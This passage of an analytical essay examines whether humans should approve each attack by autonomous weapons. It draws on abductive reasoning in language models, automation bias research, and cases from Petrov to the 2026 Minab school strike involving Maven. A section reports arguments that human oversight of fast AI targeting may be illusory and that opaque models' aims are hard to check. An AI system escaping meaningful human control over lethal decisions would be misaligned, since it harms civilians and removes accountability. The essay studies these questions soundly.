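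Abduction means inferring an explanation from an observation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. The inference may be wrong, since a neighbour may have left a sprinkler on. Deduction would go from cause to effect, concluding that if it rained, the lawn must be wet. Induction would generalise from many wet lawns to a rule.

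The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its classic form, which Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) quote in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on language models. Colonel Andrle's suspicion about the Russian-made air-defence system that an F-35 failed to identify fits it well:

1. Something surprising happens: the aircraft cannot identify a system that intelligence reports say is there.
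2. If a certain explanation were true, this would be no surprise: a radar in a war reserve mode would not match the library.
3. So there is reason to suspect that the explanation is true.

Induction alone has trouble with the first example of anything. A model trained on ten thousand unpowered shells can infer that the next one will probably be unpowered too, but nothing in those examples suggests a motor. If Hunter and Bowen are right that no amount of training can fix this, then a second machine can't take over when the first meets something new, and a person will always have to.

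Their subject is command, and the outline of a podcast with both of them, Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, includes the line "Targeting things is a command decision". On that view, the claim also covers any weapon that selects its own targets.

Even if a weapon's dependence on its designers does support human control, it supports the need for engineers better than the need for operators. Somebody can stop a weapon just by noticing that it has met something unexpected, but the people who repair it also have to explain what happened, which is often slow. Months after the Iskander missiles changed, RUSI was still weighing three explanations. An operator with ten seconds may recognise a familiar trick but will seldom work out a new one in that time.

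Hunter and Bowen also rely on a result from the theory of computation. In a note to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering, which implies that no program can work out the winner from every possible position. But people have no such procedure either, and they still win at Magic. The proof rules out a perfect player but has no bearing on whether people or machines play better.

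### What general-purpose models do to the claim

Ordinary software could do part of abduction long before language models. *Wiring the 'Why'* divides it into two stages, generating possible explanations and selecting the best one. Selection can be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an air-defence battery normally hits 80% of its targets and has just missed three in a row. Before the misses, its crew thought there was a 5% chance that the enemy had a new missile, which the battery would hit only 20% of the time. The score for each explanation is its earlier probability multiplied by the chance that it would produce three misses:

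- nothing has changed: 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0076
- new missile: 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0256
- probability of a new missile: 0.0256 ÷ (0.0256 + 0.0076) ≈ 77%

A computer can do this faster and more consistently than a crew, but it can only weigh the causes that somebody has thought to list. If the true cause is a faulty batch of interceptors and nobody listed that possibility, the calculation will still point to a new missile.

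Language models can often suggest explanations and pick the most likely one. In an example from Floridi and colleagues, a model suggests that a car might not start on a cold morning because of a weak battery or thickened oil, then picks the battery as more likely. Floridi and colleagues nevertheless hold that such models only appear to reason abductively. They say a model reproduces the patterns of explanations people have written, without checking them against the world, and tends to offer an explanation even when the evidence supports none.

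Floridi and colleagues analyse models that complete text. A coding agent can also run a test, find that its explanation fails and try another. They accept that added tools or people can do this checking, and take the need for them as support for their view. For a weapon, however, the useful comparison is between whole systems. If a model with tools finds the right explanation and confirms it, it matters little to the user that the model could not have done so alone. Codex's success in recognising changes to the submarine game, for instance, is hard to describe as just generalisation from earlier examples.

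Newer tests show where models are still weak. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of abductive tasks. Qwen-3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, chose the better of the supplied explanations for everyday stories 92% of the time. When Qwen had to write its own explanations, a second model judged only 53% of them correct. Some of the others may have been reasonable but different from the reference answer.

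The result most relevant to war comes from a task in which the models had to name the group behind a cyberattack. They received evidence in four to six batches and gave an answer after each, but they rarely revised their first answer. An enemy could exploit this by planting misleading evidence early. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, and it switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models it used, so the best current systems probably do better.

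Hunter and Bowen treat machine learning and narrow AI as the same thing. That was fair for most military software in 2023, but today's language models are built with machine learning and are not narrow. The claim that no amount of data or computing can produce abduction is no longer convincing. But most weapons carry software that cannot come up with a new explanation, and no public test shows a model doing so in seconds, from battlefield data, while an enemy tries to mislead it. Together, these are a good reason for human supervision today, though that could change.

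Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article for the US Army War College, describes a division of labour in which machines would sort data and propose explanations, and commanders and their staffs would judge which explanation is most plausible. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether an object is an enemy tank is a puzzle, and testers can measure how often a machine gets it right. What the enemy intends to do next is a mystery, so Pfaff would judge the people and machines together by how well they revise their view as the situation changes.

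### Goldfarb and Lindsay: better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay defend a role for people without claiming that machines reason badly. Their main article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021), starts from the distinction between prediction and judgement that Lindsay also uses to explain why automation disappoints in war. They add that as machine learning makes prediction easier, judgement about what each outcome is worth becomes more valuable, because judgement complements prediction.

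Suppose a drone finds a vehicle that may be a missile launcher or a bus. Hitting a launcher is worth 10 points and holding fire is worth 0. Commanders disagree about whether hitting a bus should count as −200 or −1,000:

| Chance that it is a launcher | Average value of firing, if a bus counts −200 | Average value of firing, if a bus counts −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −95 | −495 |
| 90% | −11 | −91 |
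| 99% | +7.9 | −0.1 |

With a prediction of 50% or 90%, the drone should hold fire on either view, so the commanders don't have to agree on how to value the lives of a bus full of people. At 99%, the decision depends on which view they take. Their agreement therefore matters more as the prediction improves.

This doesn't yet put anyone in the loop. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if people can specify their judgement in advance, one decision at the top can govern a large number of automated actions. A government could set the value at −1,000 for every drone it owns. People have to judge case by case only when the situations are too varied to specify beforehand, so the authors sort military work by the difficulty of the judgement and the supply of data:

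| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement is easy to define | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| Judgement is difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Autonomous weapons can easily end up in the "automation is risky" cell. Their goal is clear, but poor data may lead them to the wrong target, and an enemy can push them into that cell by changing the problem.

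In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) analyse a choice between a safe action and a risky one, where working out the value of each possible outcome takes effort. They find that prediction and judgement increase each other's value only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In war, judgement is often too difficult, and if nobody can say what an outcome is worth, a better forecast of it may not help anyone decide.

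A model could also learn from records of earlier decisions to predict what a commander would decide. This would turn judgement into another prediction task, with the same weakness in new situations.

Goldfarb and Lindsay say more plainly than most advocates of human control that relying on people has its own weakness. Enemies will try to undermine people's judgement too, with disinformation or with targets that are morally hard to strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly predict that armies will need more good judgement at many levels. Whether a person should approve each attack is a separate question, and the answer depends on the weapon's cell in the table.

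### The case against trusting people

The second premise can be used to argue against the fourth, because if war changes too fast for software, it may also change too fast for people to learn from experience. Two professors at the US Army War College, Gerras and Hill, make this case in *Meat Versus Machines*. They call the superiority of human intuition "a dangerous assumption" and want the armed forces to test it.

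Experts sometimes make excellent snap decisions. Experienced firefighters, for example, match a fire to similar ones they remember and quickly find an approach that works. Gerras and Hill cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that such expertise can be trusted only when the environment is predictable, the expert has practised in it repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear. War seldom meets any of these conditions, and many people who make mistakes in war die before they can learn from them.

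They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better, partly because experts are inconsistent and may reach different conclusions from the same data.

Meehl's findings are strong evidence against human judgement in cases like those a formula was built on, but weaker evidence about new kinds of cases. Meehl acknowledged this. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An operator who sees children run towards a target has the same kind of knowledge. However, people also tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

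In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Thomas Simpson describes the military version of this difficulty. He recalls AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, in which the program played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Fan Hui, the European champion, said that people never play it because "it's just bad". Many later considered it the move that won the game.

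A commander who receives such a recommendation can reject it and defend the decision by accepted military standards, but may give up a decisive advantage. *When the World's at Stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that the problem will grow because the more inventive a machine's advice becomes, the harder it is for people to see why it is right.

A strange recommendation may therefore mean that the machine has found something brilliant or that one of its assumptions has failed. The operator can't tell which from the strangeness alone, but it helps to know how much the situation differs from the test conditions. AlphaGo had practised countless times under the same rules, which was a good reason to trust its move. An equally strange suggestion from a weapon being used against an unfamiliar enemy for the first time deserves much less trust.

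Gerras and Hill have shown that nobody should take the fourth premise for granted, but not that machines do better when assumptions fail. They mainly propose research to find out. Whether people or machines do better probably depends on the task. People are poor at tracking ten missiles at once, but they know a great deal about schools, funerals and buses that isn't encoded in a missile's software.

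### Arguments that would outlast the dependence

If engineers built a weapon that noticed every change in conditions and corrected itself perfectly, the third premise would be false and the argument from dependence would fail. Many people would still object to it. Some hold that a machine that decides to kill a person violates that person's dignity, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. Others hold that somebody must be answerable for each killing, and that a machine cannot be.

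The argument from dependence can also apply in full where the argument from dignity does not. An automatic system that shoots at an incoming missile can fail if the missile flies in an unexpected way, but there is nobody on board the missile whose dignity the system could violate.

In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, combines the two kinds of argument. Ramos writes that AI cannot replace people in close ground combat: "The problem isn't data or computing power. It's judgment". Ramos also writes that computers dehumanise their targets, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

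It opens with the author's own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and the platoon hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The story counts against the accuracy of human judgement, since Ramos got it wrong even though several sources seemed to agree. It supports the argument from responsibility much better, because it was clear who had to answer for the order.

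Simpson argues that even when a commander approves each action, responsibility can be divided if the commander is following advice that nobody can fully explain. The designers, the officers who bought the system and the commander may each be partly responsible, and some of the blame may fall on no one.

People who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds weaken their case when they base it on the software being brittle, because each technical improvement will seem to refute it. People who want human control only because the software is brittle should be able to name the test results that would change their minds.

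## When a human in the loop reduces errors

Requiring a person to approve each attack lowers a weapon's error rate when the person has information the machine lacks and has time to use it. Approval can also raise the error rate, because people hesitate or misread screens. To measure the effect, testers can compare the weapon's error rate when it acts alone with its rate under human approval.

### What approval costs and what it saves

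An illustrative calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that a weapon acting alone makes an error in 1% of attacks inside its operating envelope and in 60% outside it. With human approval the rates are 3% and 30%. A shot that comes too late counts as an error, which is the main reason approval does worse inside the envelope. If p is the chance that an attack falls outside the envelope, the total error rates are:

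- machine alone: 1% × (1 − p) + 60% × p
- with approval: 3% × (1 − p) + 30% × p

Human approval adds two percentage points of error for attacks inside the envelope and removes 30 for attacks outside it. If p is the share of attacks outside the envelope, the two effects cancel out when 2 × (1 − p) = 30 × p, which gives p = 2 ÷ 32 = 6.25%. Approval therefore reduces errors overall if more than one attack in 16 falls outside the envelope.

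Now suppose the person cuts the error rate outside the envelope only from 60% to 59%. The totals are then equal when 2 × (1 − p) = 1 × p, so p = 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

| Attacks outside the envelope | Machine alone | Approver who helps (30% outside) | Approver who barely helps (59% outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 6.25% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.2% |
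| 70% | 42.3% | 21.9% | 42.2% |

An approver who barely helps is worth having only when two-thirds of attacks fall outside the weapon's envelope, and nobody should use the weapon under those conditions. A Q-53 radar operator who sees a false target only as a set of coordinates is close to being such an approver.

The calculation counts every error equally. Giving wrongful attacks more weight would usually favour approval, but only if the person can actually recognise them.

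### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the system's satellite data, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

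Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it up to the people who could order a launch. If he had reported the attack as real, they would have had only minutes to decide. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* repeats a popular version in which Petrov himself decided not to fire missiles back, though he had none to fire.

Petrov gave his reasons in interviews, including with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He had been taught that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense. He also knew that the warning system was new and had flaws, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. The lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first, since the radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. Petrov said later that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

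None of these reasons required Petrov to understand why the satellites had failed. He knew something about American war plans that the software did not take into account, and he had several minutes to think. In the terms of the calculation, he was an approver who helps a great deal outside the envelope.

Petrov's decision is still a single case, and people remember it because he was right. If the attack had been real, the same disbelief would have delayed the Soviet response. Petrov thought that some of his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack, so a country that relies on such judgement depends partly on who is on shift.

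### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, and its captain made the decision to fire.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner was climbing on a normal commercial route and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry found that an operator had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport that Flight 655 had just left.

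The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The large displays in the command centre did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew radioed repeated warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor.

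The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to interpret the data as evidence of one. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat but did not tell the Vincennes in time.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. The paper says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code, but the crew had to work out what they implied.

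Nobody can say whether Aegis would have fired if the crew had let it operate automatically, because that would have depended on the rules they had set. But the case shows that a person can introduce an error even when the data are correct. The crew also had outside information, such as a timetable of commercial flights, but misread it in the rush.

### Patriot, 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting the machine too much. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot.

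The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, although Iraq was thought to pose a much narrower threat. The battery interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment was faulty. The battery also had no direct link to the wider air picture because its own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

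The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and had taught them little about spotting false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was hard to justify at the time because the crew believed the Tornado was a missile heading for them.

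In the Hornet case, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. The officer had not meant to approve an attack, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting in Iraq, while Patriots faced nine enemy missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The panel noted that the army had designed Patriot to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks and had trained operators to trust its software, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many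 friendly aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed. The soldiers who could have stopped the Tornado engagement had almost no evidence apart from the machine's label, whereas Petrov had doubts about the machine and a separate reason to think it was wrong.

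### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation, as those who attacked the Tornado did, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how people take a machine's advice. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied how much testing or training they said the adviser had received.

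People with the least experience with AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice, those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect of experience levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore worsen operators' judgement if it made them more confident without teaching them where the system fails.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. These cadets showed better-calibrated trust in the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, since many cadets will command soldiers who use such systems. But the cadets volunteered, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and they were not under fire. The researchers say they cannot prove that military education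 caused the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. So if engineers reduce the error rate inside the envelope, operators see fewer mistakes, check less carefully, and may catch fewer of the errors outside it. An approver who started at 30% could drift towards 59% without anyone changing the equipment.

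Distrust can also persist after a system improves. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes over an F-16 when it is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled the aircraft up for no reason, so many pilots switched the system off. They kept doing so after it had become reliable, and most flights did not use it until there were policy orders and a new generation of pilots.

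The broadest evidence comes from civilian tasks. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically clear. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

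| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews too often overruled it when it was right. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds seem to have judged better when to accept its advice. Across all the studies, combining people with AI usually helped when the people were better alone and hurt when the AI was better alone.

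This closely matches the calculation, since a weapon is usually better than its operator in the conditions it was designed for and may be worse outside them. But most of the experiments gave people ordinary screen tasks with no enemy, so they support the general pattern more than any particular number for a weapon.

Human analysts have outperformed AI in some military image analysis. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which the Maven system correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Later versions have very probably improved, but at those rates a person who checked each image could have corrected many of Maven's errors.

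### Chess after the programs pulled ahead

For some years, chess seemed to show that a person and a machine together would always beat a machine alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, promoted a form of chess in which players may consult computers. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an open tournament under these rules against grandmasters who also had computers.

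A team of amateurs with three computers won a chess tournament largely because they knew when to make a computer look deeper into a position and which computer to believe when the three disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Phillips-Levine and colleagues therefore want the armed forces to recruit and train people who understand how their software behaves.

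The advantage of teaming a person with a chess program shrank as the programs improved. In a large online event in 2014, teams still outscored programs playing alone, by about 53 wins to 42. In a similar event in 2017, a program playing alone came first. By 2020, as Lohn noted, computers alone played the best chess. Correspondence players may still consult programs for days over a move, but at the highest level nearly all their games are draws, so a person can add little.

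Chess is the clearest example of a program working within the conditions it was trained for, because the rules never change and programs have practised against almost every kind of sensible play. The ring attack takes a Go program outside those conditions. An amateur helping KataGo would ruin its play by choosing its routine moves, but one who had learned the attack could save the game by recognising the ring in time and otherwise leaving the program alone.

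The 2005 result is therefore weak evidence for requiring a person to approve every attack. It is better evidence for training specialist "AI operators", as Feldman and colleagues want to do.

### Minutes for counterfire, seconds for missile defence

Even a well-informed person needs time. In a counterfire example from the Lieber Institute, a rocket launcher fires at an enemy gun 50 kilometres away. Checking the detection, clearing the airspace, getting approval and sending the order take one to two minutes at best, and the rocket takes about another minute to arrive. The enemy crew may drive away during those two or three minutes.

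A person approving counterfire might have 20 or 30 seconds to decide. That is enough time to look at live drone video and see a crowd around the enemy gun. Without that video, the person could only check the coordinates against a map of places where firing is forbidden, which software can do faster. Requiring approval would then lose some chances to fire and prevent almost no errors. Commanders who want approval to be useful in counterfire need a drone over the area before the first shell lands.

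Ships have even less time against missiles that fly just above the sea. Suppose a radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile flies at five metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away:

- at 300 metres per second: 28,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 93 seconds to impact
- at 900 metres per second: 28,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 31 seconds to impact

The radar must confirm the track, and the interceptor must fly out and hit the missile at a safe distance, which leaves much less time for a decision. Against the faster missile, it may be ten seconds or less. Phillips-Levine and colleagues accept that missile defence may be too fast for human reactions, and that the crew must then let the system work by itself.

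The useful human decision in such a case comes earlier, when someone chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode. The captain of a warship can find out in advance whether airliners cross the area. The Patriot crews of 2003 had one minute to question the system's classification, but someone could have narrowed its criteria for recognising a missile in the weeks before.

### The school at Minab

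A shortage of time can also be a choice, as the worst targeting error of the 2026 Iran war suggests. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give somewhat different numbers.

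The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American databases still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by about 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and senior officials have said publicly that Palantir's target-ranking software, Maven Smart System, helped choose them.

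US officials have told several news organisations that American forces hit the school, but the government has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but no court has ruled on this.

AI's role in the school strike in Iran is disputed. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed analysts for missing changes in the images. By this account, the site had probably been on a target list for years, and a computer comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, called AI's part in the strike unclear.

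Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review placed the emphasis differently when they spoke to Bloomberg in September, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). They blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

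These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a database, and others may then have assumed that the software would catch the error. If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias in which nobody acts because the software gives no warning. It would not mean that Maven chose a school by its own reasoning, and no public evidence shows that it did.

An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The people who approved the strike apparently had the same outdated record as the machine, so their approval could add very little. Unlike a mobile gun, a building cannot move, so nothing about the target required them to hurry. Commanders had chosen the pace of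 the opening attack.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people worked around the clock, each target could get about 29 minutes of one person's time, although analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army unit using Maven, with 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 must have done work that a computer now does faster, but some may also have been the people who would have questioned a suspicious detail, such as a playground on a naval base.

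Specialists in preventing civilian deaths were also scarce. Torpey reports that their team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team had reviewed the site before the launch. After the strike, Palantir added functions that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and they have reportedly found some already. It may be better for software to check people's work than the reverse when the error is an old record among thousands.

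### Whether oversight is an illusion

Several writers argue more broadly that a human in the loop gives only the appearance of control. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in very fast systems will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the AI and change settings without permission. It argues that, at best, they will maintain an illusion of control while machines decide in practice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that armed forces have never made human control a standard condition for using machines. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough.

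Another version of the claim is about the opacity of large models. The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that people cannot properly oversee a system when they cannot tell what it is really trying to do, and he calls for more research into models' inner workings. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, supports that research but rejects the comparison with human intentions. It says the model involved at Minab had no hidden aim and was working from old data, a kind of failure that engineers can measure. The reply assumes that a model helped select the school, which is still disputed, but its distinction between hidden aims and measurable failures is useful either way.

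Human oversight can work even when a system is opaque. Petrov correctly judged the satellite warning to be false without knowing why the satellites were wrong. But a transparent system would not have prevented the attack on Minab. It could have shown that its recommendation rested on a database entry listing the site as military, and an approver who trusted the same database would have agreed.

Opacity makes it harder to predict which conditions will cause a failure, so outside evidence matters more. The War Room prediction is most convincing when people lack both time and evidence of their own, as in the Tornado case. It is less convincing for a planned strike on a building, where commanders could give a reviewer a recent photograph, an hour and the authority to reject the strike.

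Armed forces could measure how well human approvers judge targets. Airports already do something similar by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners inspect. A targeting staff could put known errors, such as a hospital with an outdated military label, into a practice list, then count how many errors the approvers catch and how many valid targets they reject. Those two counts would replace the invented numbers in the calculation and show whether approvers perform worse when the list grows from 50 targets a day to 1,000.

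Practice lists contain only the errors that somebody thought of, so the rest have to be learned from real operations. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. In late November 2026, almost nine months after the attack on Minab, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

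## How much autonomy laws and military policy allow

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The general law of war still binds anyone who uses these weapons. Commanders may attack only military targets, must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain.

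A soldier with a rifle makes that judgement a moment before the shot. A commander who sends out a drone to search for an hour has to judge at launch what will be true when the drone finds something. If one of the drone's operating assumptions fails in the meantime, the judgement may be out of date by the time of the attack. Most rules on autonomy are meant to limit how far apart the human decision and the attack can be.

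### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They classify a weapon by who selects its targets:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
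- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

A "specific group" means something like one particular column of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a given model. A missile sent after that column is therefore semi-autonomous even if it chooses which tank to hit, while a drone sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous, even though both could run the same software. A heat-seeking missile that follows a flare is still semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what people intended the weapon to attack.

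Designers must build all these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase had not changed since the first version in 2012 and that American diplomats have relied on it heavily at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The vagueness is of some use because a ship's crew with ten seconds to decide cannot exercise the same kind of judgement as a targeting staff with a week, but it also makes it hard to name a weapon that would clearly break the rule.

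People have misread the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders mistook its review process for a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Michael Horowitz, the automation bias researcher who was in charge of the policy when it was updated in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

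Under the review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle by attacking equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The review has so little public history that it is hard to judge. Breaking Defense (2023) reasoned that either no proposed weapon had ever triggered it, or any that did had received a waiver.

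### What happens when the assumptions fail

The directive sets a more realistic standard for testing weapons against enemies than its reputation suggests. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works against adaptive adversaries who are "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense mentioned adaptive adversaries in the 2012 version and added the wording on countermeasures in 2023. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, as well as faulty code. An autonomous weapon trial that omitted a tactic as ordinary as volley fire would not meet this standard.

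Testers can include only the countermeasures that somebody has thought of, so other requirements address problems that appear after testing. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor changes in its environment, its data and the way units use it. After any software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the weapon must go through the senior review again.

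The directive thus treats dependence on designers as normal and makes a working update cycle a condition of approval. However, it gives no number of days, and it requires both fast updates and reviews that slow them down. Suppose the enemy changes its methods every 42 days, each response needs a new review, and a review takes 30 days. The weapon would then be out of date for 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 71% of the time, even if engineers wrote and tested each correction instantly.

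Officials can reduce the delay by approving a range of future changes at the start, since only changes outside that range need a new review. But a very wide range would make the first approval nearly meaningless. The waiver removes the requirement for senior review but not the duty to test, which seems the right choice when a force needs to move quickly.

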